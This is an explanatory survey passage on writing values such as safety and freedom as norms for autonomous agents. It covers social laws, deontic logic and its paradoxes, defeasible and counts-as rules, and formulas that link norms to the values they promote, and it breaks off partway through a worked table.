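# Encoding values such as safety and freedom as social norms for autonomous agents

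## Values, norms and agents that follow norms

Autonomous agents are programs or robots that choose their own actions. One way to give them values such as safety or freedom is to write norms, meaning rules about what an agent must, may or must not do, and to pick the norms that serve those values. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of border control at an international airport. The authority could let every passenger cross with no further step, which serves free movement, or it could make passengers register a passport or fill in a form, which serves safety but restricts free movement. It can't do both, so the choice depends largely on which value the society prefers.

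A value is an abstract standard, such as safety or freedom, by which people judge actions, outcomes and norms as better or worse. It is not tied to any particular situation. Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023), in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, take this point from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and illustrate it with gender equality, which means equal pay and equal chances of promotion at work and an even split of the chores at home.

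A norm is a rule that obliges, permits or prohibits an action for certain agents under certain conditions. The deontic operator (from a Greek word for what is binding) is the part that marks the action as obligatory, permitted or prohibited. Unlike a value, a norm applies to a particular situation. Serramia and colleagues mention the convention of wearing dark clothes at a funeral, which promotes respect. The convention applies only at funerals, though people can show respect anywhere. Montes and colleagues add that each individual holds values, whereas norms apply to the whole group. Two passengers may rank safety and free movement in opposite orders and still face the same border rules.

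A social norm rests on the expectations of a group rather than on a written law. In 1965 the sociologist Jack Gibbs described its ingredients: a shared judgement of how people ought to behave, a shared expectation of how they will behave, and reactions to what they do, including sanctions (quoted in Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006, *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*). *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives queuing in public spaces as an example of a social norm and traffic law as an example of a legal one. Someone who jumps a queue faces complaints rather than a fine, and blame and spontaneous exclusion are often enough to maintain such a norm, according to *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2008). Serramia and colleagues' formal definition covers the operator, the addressee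 and the action but not who upholds the rule, so a border regulation and a queuing custom have the same form.

### From social laws to values

In a normative multi-agent system, explicit norms coordinate the behaviour of a group of software agents, sometimes with people among them. In the 2006 definition by Boella and colleagues, the agents can decide whether to follow the norms, and the system sets limits on how far the agents may change them. By 2008, researchers at a workshop had agreed on a longer definition, which adds mechanisms for communicating norms, detecting violations and enforcing compliance.

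The early work concerned traffic. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) considered a project to put about a hundred mobile robots, programmed by different members of the department, in a Stanford building. No single programmer could plan for every robot, since robots would come and go. Resolving each encounter as it arose would either swamp a central controller with requests or require the robots to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a social law requiring every robot to keep to the right of the path. If all the robots obey, no two collide head-on and nobody has to arbitrate.

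Such laws take away freedom, and Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out how much on an idealised grid of n by n squares. For robots that cannot sense one another, they devised a law that sends every robot along one fixed, snaking loop through all the squares. It prevents every collision and gets every robot to its goal, but the journey can take on the order of n² steps. On a ten by ten grid, a robot whose goal is the square directly behind it makes 99 moves. If robots can detect others one square away, a law can instead lay one-way lanes over the grid and give priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first. Robots still never collide, and their programmers can plan routes close to the best ones. Shoham and Tennenholtz wanted this kind of balance between the programmers' freedom and cooperation among the robots. They also showed that finding a useful law automatically is NP-complete in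 general, so no known method solves all large cases quickly.

Freedom in this work meant room to choose a route, and nobody attached values to the laws. The approach also left open whether agents would obey the designer's laws. Tennenholtz (1998) noted that the theory assumes they will, although some laws might look irrational when a different designer builds each agent. A second open question was how to choose when several laws would work. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, compared laws by minimality and simplicity, and other researchers used criteria such as stability or compactness.

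In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) justified norms by the values they serve. They drew on research in which values give agents reasons to prefer one state of affairs to another, and in which two agents can accept different arguments about what to do simply because they rank the values differently. Serramia and colleagues therefore went a little too far in 2018 when they wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no other authors had considered the values that norms support. Their new contribution was to make value support a term in the calculation that selects a whole set of norms.

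### Rules that nobody can break

A designer can also secure compliance by making prohibited actions impossible, which researchers call regimentation. In *Rules are Made to be Broken*, Bench-Capon and Modgil compare it to putting bollards at the entrance to a park, adapting an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Bollards keep vehicles out, whereas a driver can ignore a sign and risk a fine. At the airport, a gate that opens only after a machine has read a passport regiments the check. Passengers could walk past the desk if an officer merely told them to stop there.

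*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes physical constraints, which always hold, from norms, which an agent can violate at the risk of a sanction. For example, a car cannot drive through a wall, but it can run a red light. Regimentation makes violating the norm impossible, so the car could not run the light.

Several authors hold that a rule nobody can break is not a norm. Bench-Capon and Modgil credit the argument to Jones and Sergot and to Governatori. They point out that under regimentation agents can only comply or stay out, so the rules resemble those of a game. A chess player who moves a rook diagonally, for example, has stopped playing chess rather than committed an offence within it. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, states that agents can violate norms without breaking the system in which the norms appear.

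The more serious part of this disagreement concerns what a designer can write down; the rest is about the word "norm" and matters little to a designer. Jones and Sergot (1995), in *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, use the library regulations at Imperial College as their example. They argue that designers need deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, whenever they must distinguish what ought to be the case from what is the case. A model of a library that allows only punctual returns cannot represent a rule about late books. Permissions cause a related difficulty. Boella and colleagues observed in 2006 that a designer can represent obligations and prohibitions as constraints on behaviour, but that this does not seem to work for permissions, such as permission to use a shared resource.

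Bench-Capon and Modgil grant that regimentation has one large advantage, which is that the designer can prove the unwanted situation will never arise, provided that the world stays within the model. But bollards also stop an ambulance, and the designer may not have modelled a heart attack in the park. The method therefore suits closed and simple systems better than open ones. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) also identifies a physical limit for agents that run buildings. When a norm concerns a physical state rather than an action, the designer can block a non-compliant command but cannot rule out a violation. For example, a control system can refuse every order to turn off the heating, but the room may still go cold because the boiler has failed.

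Recent experiments with language models use norms that agents can break. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents receive norms in plain words in their prompts, such as a ban on posting toxic content, and then compete for rewards. An agent can still post such content, but others can report the agent for it. In the simplest version, any report removes the accused agent, which earns nothing from then on. Since one agent's loss is another's gain in these settings, this version gives agents an obvious motive for false reports, and the paper also explores more robust versions.

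### Norms as constraints, values as objectives

An agent with both norms and values needs a way to combine them. In *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, Sileno and Zurek (2026) treat norms as constraints that conduct either meets or violates, and values as objectives that conduct serves to varying degrees. For example, a passenger either has or has not registered a passport, while a change at a border can improve safety a little or a lot, and may restrict free movement as it does so. Sileno and Zurek do not require numbers for such comparisons. People may be able to give only a partial ranking, in which some options have no settled order between them.

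Where numbers are available, the proposal takes a compact form. Let *S* be the set of situations and *A* the set of actions. Each norm marks some pairs of a situation *s* and an action *a* as forbidden, permitted or obligatory, and can leave other pairs unmarked. Together the norms delimit an acceptable region, written *AR*. A value function *v*(*s*, *a*) gives the degree to which action *a* serves the value in situation *s*. The best action is then

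$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_{a \in A} v(s,a) \quad \text{subject to } (s,a) \in AR$$

In words: discard every action outside the acceptable region, then take the remaining action that serves the value best. (With several values, the agent first combines them into one score, often by a weighted sum.)

Suppose a border agent values only free movement and can wave a passenger through, scan a passport or hold a long interview. Waving the passenger through serves free movement best. If a norm forbids crossing without a passport check, the agent scans the passport instead, because a scan delays the passenger less than an interview. The example also illustrates Sileno and Zurek's two limiting cases. Without norms, the agent waves everyone through, and with norms but no value to pursue, it has no reason to prefer the scan to the interview.

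How an agent treats actions that no norm mentions depends on its default. A permissive default allows everything the norms do not forbid, while a restrictive default allows only what they explicitly permit or require. Suppose that no border norm mentions photographing passengers' faces. Under the permissive default, the agent may take photographs, and it will do so if they raise its score. Under the restrictive default, it may not do so until somebody writes a permission. An oversight in the norms may therefore lead a permissive agent to do something harmful or a restrictive agent to withhold something useful.

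Obligations need extra care under either default. If the norms oblige passengers to register but do not explicitly forbid walking past the desk, the permissive region still includes walking past. The designer has to add the principle that omitting an obligatory action is forbidden. Sileno and Zurek let the designer's choice of deontic logic settle such questions, and they present their formulas as a sketch.

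The formula is also in some tension with the idea that norms can be broken. An agent that follows it never picks a forbidden action, whereas Boella and colleagues insisted in 2006 that norms are soft constraints, not hard ones. The tension is limited because the formula covers only norms to which the agent has committed itself. Other agents can still act outside the acceptable region, and the same test then detects a violation. If the norms leave no acceptable action, Sileno and Zurek add overriding rules, guided by the values, that permit some actions again. An agent that sometimes breaks a norm for the sake of a value would still need more than this formula.

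Sileno and Zurek warn that the boundary of the acceptable region can exclude high-value conduct, and that the norms that draw it may fail to promote the values they exist to serve. Suppose border officers never read the forms that passengers fill in. Every passenger complies, but the queue grows and nobody is safer. The formula cannot reveal this failure because it compares actions inside the region without evaluating the region itself. Norms can also be incomplete, open to misreading or out of date. Somebody therefore has to keep assessing norms against the values, separately from checking compliance.

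### The case for writing values as norms

Given that risk, a designer might prefer to put the values into the agent directly. According to Sileno and Zurek, in most current work on language models developers do something close to this by training a model further on suitable data, adjusting its internal activations or giving it principles in ordinary language.

The argument for norms starts from the fact that people can read and inspect an explicit norm before any agent acts on it. Montes and colleagues describe examining a norm either by reasoning formally about the behaviour it would induce or by simulation. In both cases, the examiner compares the expected outcome with the values. They want agents to examine norms this way themselves, so that agents could help choose the norms of their own society.

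Conduct prescribed by norms is also easier to monitor than outcomes, which, as Sileno and Zurek point out, may be delayed, uncertain or hard to attribute. An officer can see at once whether a passenger has registered a passport, but it may take years to learn whether the border has made the country safer, and even then people may disagree about the cause. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* applies similar reasoning to buildings. Inspectors now verify a design document once, before construction, but agents that make decisions every day need continuous checks, which machine-readable norms make possible. Norms are easiest to check when they refer to something observable. For less observable violations, such as breaches of the ban on toxic content, *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* simply assumes an oracle that determines whether an agent has broken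 the norm.

Finally, a norm and its value together explain why an action is required. According to Sileno and Zurek, newcomers to a group meet its norms first and may later learn which values those norms are meant to promote; the values matter most in hard cases, where the rule alone does not settle what to do. A passenger who asks why she must fill in a form can be told that a rule requires it and that the authority adopted the rule for safety. She can then dispute whether the form makes anyone safer, or whether safety should outrank free movement at that border.

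## Writing a norm as an if-then rule

Before an agent can check or explain a norm, somebody has to write the norm in a form that a program can process. Take the park rule "no cycling in the park when it is crowded". The condition is that a person is in the park and the park is crowded. The addressee is anyone with the role of visitor, the action is cycling, and the deontic operator is prohibition. Serramia and colleagues, like others who work on selecting norms, put the condition first and the rest after it:

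$$\langle \text{condition},\ \text{operator}(\text{role}, \text{action}) \rangle$$

With Prh for a prohibition, Obl for an obligation and Per for a permission, the park rule and a border rule become

$$\langle \{\text{in park}, \text{crowded}\},\ \text{Prh}(\text{visitor}, \text{cycle}) \rangle$$

$$\langle \{\text{at border}\},\ \text{Obl}(\text{passenger}, \text{register passport}) \rangle$$

To apply the park rule, a program keeps a list of facts about the current situation. Suppose the list for a visitor called Ana contains "in park", "crowded" and "raining". Both parts of the condition are on the list, so the program marks cycling as forbidden for Ana. The rain doesn't matter because the condition does not mention it. When the crowd leaves, the program removes "crowded" from the list and the prohibition no longer applies. A separate test checks whether Ana violates the norm by comparing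 what she does with what the norm forbids. Every part of a condition must be true for the norm to apply, so a ban on cycling when the park is crowded or icy has to be written as two norms.

This notation has no place for time, so it cannot specify when a passenger has failed to meet an obligation to register. Alechina, Logan and Dastani, in the Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), describe norms that also carry a deadline and a sanction. For the border, the condition might be landing, the deadline leaving the arrivals hall and the sanction a fine. The obligation starts when the passenger lands and lasts until she registers or violates it by leaving the hall. Detecting a violation requires knowing the person's history, because an unregistered person outside the hall may be a passenger who slipped through or someone who came to meet a friend.

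An older, algebraic tradition treats a norm as an implication from circumstances to a normative position, meaning what an agent may, must or must not bring about. *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* (Odelstad and Boman, 2018) represents a norm as an ordered pair of a descriptive "ground" and a normative "consequence". Its example is a team of robots collecting nuclear waste on a grid, each in the middle of a protected zone of nine squares. Under one norm, if two robots' zones do not overlap (the ground), then neither robot may move so as to create an overlap of two or three squares (the consequence). Given two particular robots with separate zones, the program infers what each is forbidden to do.

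The consequence can hold more than a single operator. Odelstad and Boman build on the logicians Stig Kanger and Lars Lindahl, who considered whether an agent may bring something about, may bring about its opposite, and may do neither. Three yes-or-no answers make eight combinations, but the logic rules out three noes because the agent would have no permissible option, so seven positions remain. A border officer who may raise the barrier, lower it or leave it alone has the least restricted position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* gives an example of a narrower one, in which a stranger must not see to it that your child is disciplined or that your child goes undisciplined. In the four-part notation, a designer would have to write two prohibitions to get the same effect.

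### Why an ordinary "if" is not enough

Both notations look like the "if ... then" of ordinary logic, where "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. With that conditional, "if the park is crowded, visitors do not cycle" cannot be true when someone breaks the rule, just as the library model that allows only punctual returns cannot represent a late book. The "then" part therefore needs an "ought", as in "if the park is crowded, visitors ought not to cycle".

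The ordinary logical conditional represents norms poorly, even with an "ought" in it. It is true whenever its condition is false, so when the park isn't crowded, "if the park is crowded, visitors ought to cycle" and "if the park is crowded, visitors ought not to cycle" are both true. It also doesn't allow exceptions, because in ordinary logic adding a fact never invalidates an earlier conclusion. If being in the park implies that driving is forbidden, then driving an ambulance there is forbidden too.

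An older doubt is whether norms can have a logic at all. On the usual view, only sentences that can be true or false follow logically from one another. A command is neither true nor false, yet some norms plainly seem to follow from others. Jørgensen set out this dilemma in 1937. A common reply is to distinguish a norm from a report of one. An official who tells a driver "you may park here for one hour" grants a permission. A passer-by who says the same words reports an existing permission, and that report can be true or false.

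Standard deontic logic, the textbook system, adds an operator O to ordinary logic. O*p* means that *p* ought to be the case. A permission is then the absence of an obligation to the contrary, ¬O¬*p*, and a prohibition is an obligation not to, O¬*p*. Two principles do most of the work:

$$\text{D:}\quad Op \rightarrow \neg O\neg p$$

$$\text{K:}\quad O(p \rightarrow q) \rightarrow (Op \rightarrow Oq)$$

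In standard deontic logic, O*p* means that *p* ought to be the case. It is true when *p* holds in every acceptable world, meaning every world in which everybody meets every norm. Axiom D rules out conflicting obligations. Under axiom K, if it ought to be that *p* implies *q*, and *p* ought to be the case, then *q* ought to be the case too. A further rule makes every logical truth obligatory, which is odd but mostly harmless by itself. The system omits the principle that whatever ought to be the case is the case, because people break rules.

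The picture has some strange results. If you ought to mail a letter, then you ought to mail it or burn it, because "mailed or burned" is true in every world where you mail it. An agent that treated this as an instruction might burn the letter. D also makes conflicting obligations logically impossible, but people can easily incur them by promising one friend that they will attend a meeting and another that they won't.

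### Chisholm's puzzle

The result that did most damage to standard deontic logic came from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm in 1963. It concerns contrary-to-duty obligations, which specify what someone ought to do after violating another obligation. Chisholm's four sentences are roughly these:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
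3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

Nothing here looks contradictory, and no sentence seems to follow from the others. Now write *g* for "Jones goes" and *t* for "Jones tells them":

$$(1)\ Og \qquad (2)\ O(g \rightarrow t) \qquad (3)\ \neg g \rightarrow O\neg t \qquad (4)\ \neg g$$

By principle K, (2) implies O*g* → O*t*. Together with (1), this gives O*t*, which means Jones ought to tell them. From (3) and (4) we get O¬*t*, which means he ought not to tell them, by the ordinary step from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". Under D, O*t* and O¬*t* cannot both hold, so the formulas contradict each other even though the four sentences they translate are compatible.

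A border program could run into the same trouble if passengers ought to register, it ought to be that passengers who register go on to the exit, unregistered passengers ought not to go to the exit, and the woman at the gate has not registered. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the program could derive any instruction about her.

Two inferences give Jones conflicting duties here. Deontic detachment derives the duty to tell from the duty to go, while factual detachment derives the duty not to tell from the fact that Jones does not go. If Jones is definitely staying at home, deontic detachment fails, since following it would leave the neighbours waiting for help that never comes. But factual detachment also goes wrong if Jones could still go and merely doesn't feel like it, because his reluctance should not give him a reason to keep quiet.

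James Forrester's 1984 variant shows the problem with factual detachment more clearly. Doe ought not to kill his mother, but if he does kill her, he ought to do it gently. He does kill her, so by factual detachment he ought to kill her gently. Killing gently entails killing, and in standard deontic logic anything that an obligatory act entails is also obligatory, so Doe ought to kill his mother.

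Rewriting the sentences does not help much. If (3) becomes O(¬*g* → ¬*t*), it follows from (1) alone. If (2) becomes *g* → O*t*, it follows from (4) alone, and so does "if Jones goes, he ought to burn the house down". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone now agrees that no combination of a plain "ought" with the ordinary "if" can represent (3) faithfully.

Dropping D is no better, because in the remaining standard systems a single conflict makes everything both obligatory and forbidden, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*. Logicians call this deontic explosion and still study it, for instance in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026).

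The two duties cannot always be separated by time, with the first lapsing before the second begins. In Prakken and Sergot's example of a holiday cottage, there must be no fence, but if there is a fence, it must be white. Both requirements apply to the same fence at the same time. Parent and van der Torre list the cottage alongside Chisholm's puzzle among the examples that a logic of norms has to handle.

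### Repairing the conditional

The most direct repair treats conditional obligation as a single basic notion instead of combining an "ought" with a separate "if". It is written O(*q*/*p*) and read as "*q* is obligatory given *p*". A common approach is to rank the possible worlds and count O(*q*/*p*) as true when *q* holds in the best worlds where *p* holds. For Jones, going and telling is best, staying at home and keeping quiet is second, and the other two combinations come last. Jones goes in the best world overall, which gives sentence 1. In the best world where he goes he tells them, and in the best world where he stays at home he does not, which gives sentences 2 and 3. All four sentences can now be true together, and none is redundant.

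An agent still has to work out from "obligatory given *p*" what it should do now. In José Carmo and Andrew Jones's 2002 system, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the agent can take that step only when *p* is fixed, meaning that nobody can alter it given what the people involved have decided. Suppose you promised to help a friend on Friday and have decided not to. In their system you *ideally* ought to keep the promise and not apologise, and you *actually* ought to apologise. The encyclopedia objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings, and that it is unclear which obligation should guide action. A designer could let the actual obligation guide the agent and use the ideal one to record the violation. But what is fixed depends partly on the agent's own decisions, so an agent could replace its duty to keep a promise with a duty to apologise just by firmly resolving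 to break it, which seems too easy.

Input/output logic instead treats norms as instructions for turning facts (the input) into obligations (the output). In Parent and van der Torre's version, a conditional obligation is a pair (*a*, *x*), and a normative code is a set of such pairs. The norms are never premises that have to be true or false, which partly addresses Jørgensen's worry.

The code for Jones has three pairs: (always, *g*), (*g*, *t*) and (¬*g*, ¬*t*). The input is ¬*g*. In the simplest version of the logic, the first and third pairs match and yield *g* and ¬*t*. The second pair does not match because "Jones goes" is an obligation here, not a fact, so *t* is not derived and there is no contradiction. The program can detect the violation by comparing the output *g* with the input ¬*g*. If the designer lets outputs serve as new inputs, *g* triggers *t*, which contradicts ¬*t*. *Cumulative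 Aggregation* discusses a compromise, also due to Parent and van der Torre, which combines obligations as it chains them. From the duty to go and the duty to tell if he goes, it derives a duty to go and tell, but not a separate duty to tell.

Even the simplest version leaves Jones with an odd pair of duties, to go and not to tell them. *Avoiding pragmatic oddity* credits Prakken and Sergot with discovering this kind of problem. In the promise example, you have a duty to keep your promise and apologise for breaking it. One remedy is to discard any norm whose output contradicts the facts. Jones then has only the duty not to tell, and the program has to record the broken duty somewhere else.

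The remaining repair, defeasible rules, is the closest to ordinary programming. A defeasible rule holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, use answer set programming, a logic language in which default rules can have exceptions. In that style the park rule might read:

```
prohibited(X, cycle) :- in_park(X), crowded, not exception(X).
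exception(X) :- paramedic(X).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and "not" means that the program cannot prove what follows, so nobody has to establish that each visitor is not a paramedic. Adding the fact that Ana is a paramedic withdraws the prohibition, which the ordinary conditional would not allow. The drawback is that missing information counts against the exception. If a scanner fails to read Ana's badge, the prohibition still applies to her.

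For obligations proper, Gupta and colleagues use constraints that reject every candidate world in which the obligation is unmet. The candidate worlds represent how things ought to be, so an agent can still break the rule in the actual world. Gupta and colleagues report that the old paradoxes then disappear. The program must check each condition in the right world, because "it ought to be that if *p* then *q*" and "if *p* then it ought to be that *q*" become the same constraint, except that the program checks *p* in the candidate world for the first and in the actual world for the second.

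Defeasible rules can also conflict, so the designer needs to set priorities among them. Alechina and colleagues' survey in the Journal of Applied Logics gives the example of an agent that intends to go to a conference. It is obliged to book a cheap room and also obliged to book one near the venue, but it believes no room is both. The priority order determines which obligation becomes a goal, and the agent violates the other.

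Contrary-to-duty rules have their own form, a chain in which each obligation after the first takes effect only if the one before it is violated. In the survey's example, a customer must pay an invoice within 7 days, failing that must pay 5 per cent extra within 15 days, and failing that must pay 10 per cent extra within a month. For a bill of 100 euros, the amounts are 100, 105 and 110. The chain marks the second payment as compensation for missing the first, not as an equally good alternative.

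### Exceptions to exceptions

Benoît Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, works through a case in which a second fact cancels an exception. During its working hours, a self-driving taxi has stopped on a city road beside an almost empty car park. The norm forbids stopping when the vehicle is on the road. In arguments supplied in advance, the taxi company argues that the vehicle is a taxi and taxis may stop briefly to let customers in and out, while the police argue that there is parking nearby.

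The program treats the norm as an argument too and records which argument attacks which. The taxi argument attacks the norm, and the parking argument attacks the taxi argument. Nothing attacks the parking argument, so the program accepts it and rejects the taxi argument. This removes the norm's only attacker, so the norm is back in force, or "reinstated", and the taxi has violated it. Without the car park, the program would accept the taxi argument and reject the norm, so the same stop would not be a violation. In the company's own model, the exception also doesn't apply when a taxi is off duty.

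Alcaraz uses four terms for the status of a norm. A norm is *not activated* when the program cannot infer its condition from the facts, and *activated* when it can. An activated norm is *defeated* if an exception to it holds and *not defeated* otherwise. A norm is therefore always in one of three situations, which are not activated, activated and defeated, or activated and not defeated.

| Situation | Status of the ban on stopping | Violation? |
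|---|---|---|
| Taxi stopped in a car park, off the road | Not activated | No |
| Private car stopped on the road | Activated, not defeated | Yes |
| Working taxi stopped on the road, no parking nearby | Activated, defeated | No |
| Working taxi stopped on the road, parking nearby | Activated, not defeated | Yes |

Alcaraz also separates non-compliance from violation, which other authors often treat as the same thing. In his terms, the taxi with no parking nearby fails to comply because it does what the norm forbids, but it commits no violation because an exception has defeated the norm.

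A justified violation is different from an exemption. If the park rules exempt ambulances, an ambulance crew that drives across the grass has broken no rule. A private motorist who drives in to pick up a heart attack victim has no exemption, so she breaks the rule, very likely for a good reason. She may still have to report what she did or pay for the damaged flower beds. The program has to be able to represent this difference. When an agent ought to break a rule for the sake of a value is a separate question.

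Defeasible rules make it easy to confuse contrary-to-duty rules with exceptions. Repplinger's *Contrary-to-duty Obligations* attributes to Prakken and Sergot the objection that treating contrary-to-duty rules as reasoning with exceptions loses the distinction. In their cottage example, if a designer writes the white-fence rule as an exception to the ban on fences, a cottage with a white fence complies fully. Under the actual regulation, the owner has already broken the ban, and painting the fence white only avoids breaking a second rule. A rule that cottages on a cliff edge may have a fence would be a real exception. Both kinds of rule begin with "if", so the designer has to decide which kind each rule is before writing any code.

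### From sensor readings to social facts

Everything so far assumes that the program already has facts such as "taxi", "crowded" and "parking nearby", but sensors supply images, coordinates and speeds. Counts-as rules, also called constitutive norms, connect the two. They have the form "X counts as Y in context C", which comes from the philosopher John Searle. X is often a brute fact, such as a person walking out of a shop with an item she has not paid for, and Y is an institutional fact, such as theft. The context limits where the rule applies. In Alcaraz's version, it does not apply to the shop's manager.

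The output of one counts-as rule can be the input to the next. A detected shape with two wheels and an engine counts as a motor scooter, a motor scooter counts as a vehicle in the park, and a vehicle on the grass counts as a violation. The last step turns the prohibition itself into a counts-as rule. The survey in the Journal of Applied Logics traces this technique to work by Anderson and Kanger and illustrates it with a library, where a late book counts as a violation and a second rule attaches a fine to the violation. The designer can instead regiment the norm by choosing a different violation marker.

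These rules often decide the case. In Alcaraz's example, parking counts as nearby if the closest car park is at most 40 metres away and has at least ten free spaces. If it has only nine, the police's argument fails and the taxi's stop becomes lawful, even though a taxi needs only one space and the ban on stopping hasn't changed. "Crowded" needs a similar threshold. Suppose a three-hectare park counts as crowded above 50 people per hectare. If 160 people are there, the density is about 53 and cycling is forbidden. But if the cameras miss 15 of them, the program calculates about 48 and lets the cyclists in.

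Counts-as rules also tend to outnumber norms. Excluding the rules that only enter each norm into the debate, Alcaraz's running example has nine counts-as rules for two norms, one on speeding and one on stopping. His simulated taxi world, a ten-by-ten grid, has ten for three norms. He criticises Neufeld's earlier design for agents that learn norms partly because it takes such rules as given. Writing them requires a lot of expert knowledge, which makes the approach hard to scale.

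He advises producing many plain facts first, without guessing what they will be for, and then getting from facts to arguments in a single counts-as step. Long chains bring back the complexity the design was meant to avoid. Some facts need only a comparison, such as whether the speed is above the limit, and others need a short function, such as one that counts nearby cars. For images, sound or free text, the designer may need a trained classifier or a language model, which costs more and is harder to set up. Its mistakes carry over to the norms that rely on it. For example, if the classifier labels a pram as a vehicle, the program will validly infer that the pram may not enter the park.

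## What it means for a norm to support a value

In the if-then notation, the rule that passengers must register a passport at the border does not mention safety, so a designer has to establish the link between the norm and the value separately. The designer can assign the link by hand, compute it from how good or bad the regulated action is, or measure what happens once the norm is in force. These methods sometimes give different results for the same norm.

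### Links that a designer assigns

In their border example, Serramia and colleagues rate every norm from −1 to 1 on each value. A rate of 1 means the norm totally promotes the value, −1 means it totally demotes the value, and 0 means it has no effect on it. Permission to cross with no further step gets 1 for free movement and −1 for safety. The duties to register a passport or fill in a form each get −1 for free movement and 1 for safety.

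These rates are cruder than the scale allows. The duty to fill in a form has the same rates whether it applies to everyone, only to visitors or only to locals, although the narrower versions exempt many people. Registering a passport already has the lowest possible rate for free movement, so closing the border altogether could not get a lower one. A designer could distinguish the two by giving registration −0.2 and closure −1, but would have little basis for choosing −0.2 over −0.3.

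Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), members of the same group, later raised this objection in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*. They argue that degrees of promotion are hard to determine and that turning qualitative information into numbers invites errors and biases. They ask the designer only whether each norm promotes each value, so each norm has a list of the values it promotes. For example, permission to cross the border promotes free movement, and every duty at the border promotes safety.

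Listing only the values a norm promotes is easier, but it leaves out demotion. A border form that slightly improves safety but adds an hour to the queue is recorded only as promoting safety. *Value-aligned AI* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar) mentions a middle option, where the designer picks from several labels for degrees of promotion and demotion.

The yes-or-no version must also meet two consistency conditions. Norms that exclude each other must not promote the same value, and a general norm must promote every value that its narrower versions promote. Both conditions hold in the border example, but neither always holds. "Drive on the left" and "drive on the right" exclude each other, yet either one promotes safety. Letting all vehicles enter a park is a general version of letting ambulances enter, but only the narrower permission makes the park safer. In both cases, the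 designer would have to record something false to satisfy the conditions.

The method also has no check for wrong links. In *Value-aligned AI*'s own border example, the duty to show a passport supports free movement and the permission to cross supports safety. This is presumably a mistake, but a program would accept it and recommend passport checks to a society that puts free movement first. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, object more generally that the links enter the calculation "without further justification". The duty to fill in the forms has a rate of 1 for safety even if border officers never read them.

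### Links computed from judgements of actions

The same research group later found a way to derive the rate. A norm's effect on a value should depend on how good or bad the regulated action is by the standard of that value, and on whether the norm requires, allows or forbids the action. If picking up rubbish is civil, a duty to do it promotes civility and a ban on it demotes civility.

Two functions represent each value *v*. The first, $\alpha_v^+(a)$, gives the praiseworthiness of performing action *a*, and the second, $\alpha_v^-(a)$, gives the praiseworthiness of not performing it. Both range from −1 (wholly blameworthy) to 1 (wholly praiseworthy). One function would not be enough, because an action can be admirable without being blameworthy to omit, such as running into a burning house to save a stranger. But performing an action and skipping it cannot both be praiseworthy for the same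 value, nor can both be blameworthy:

$$\alpha_v^+(a)\cdot\alpha_v^-(a)\le 0$$

The promotion rate of norm *n* for value *v*, written $\pi(v,n)$, again lies between −1 and 1. Any formula for it must have these properties:

- The rate depends only on the norm's operator and the two judgements of the action.
- Permitting and obliging the same action never have rates of opposite sign, and prohibiting it never has a rate of the same sign as either. Zero is always allowed. This is the coherence condition.
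- If both judgements are zero, every norm about the action has a rate of zero.
- If performing the action is praiseworthy, permitting or obliging it cannot demote the value and prohibiting it cannot promote the value.
- If performing it is blameworthy, the reverse holds, and obliging it is at least as bad as permitting it.

A linear formula satisfies all of them:

$$\pi(v,n)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\alpha_v^+(a)-\alpha_v^-(a)}{2} & \text{if } n \text{ obliges } a\\[2ex] \varepsilon\cdot\dfrac{\alpha_v^+(a)-\alpha_v^-(a)}{2} & \text{if } n \text{ permits } a\\[2ex] -\dfrac{\alpha_v^+(a)-\alpha_v^-(a)}{2} & \text{if } n \text{ prohibits } a\end{cases}$$

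The designer chooses ε between 0 and 1. At 0, permissions count for nothing, and at 1 they count as much as obligations.

The worked example is the public civility game, in which agents walk from one point to another and find rubbish in their way. They can kick it aside or carry it to a bin. The two values are civility and timeliness, and the designer judges the actions as follows:

| Action | Civility: perform / skip | Timeliness: perform / skip |
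|---|---|---|
| Clean rubbish in the way | 0.8 / 0 | −0.5 / 0.5 |
| Clean all rubbish in sight | 1 / 0 | −1 / 1 |
| Kick rubbish aside | −1 / 1 | 1 / −1 |

Skipping the cleaning is neutral for civility because the rubbish does not belong to the agent. Kicking is quick, but it can spread the rubbish, block someone else's path or hurt somebody.

There are three candidate norms: a duty to clean rubbish in the way, a duty to clean all rubbish in sight, and a permission to kick rubbish aside. For the duty to clean rubbish in the way, the rate for civility is (0.8 − 0)/2 = 0.4 and the rate for timeliness is (−0.5 − 0.5)/2 = −0.5. Suppose the society ranks civility first, which gives civility a weight of 2 and timeliness a weight of 1. The norm's score is then 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.3. With ε set to 1, the other scores follow in the same way, and the last column swaps the weights:

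| Norm | Rate for civility | Rate for timeliness | Score, civility first | Score, timeliness first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
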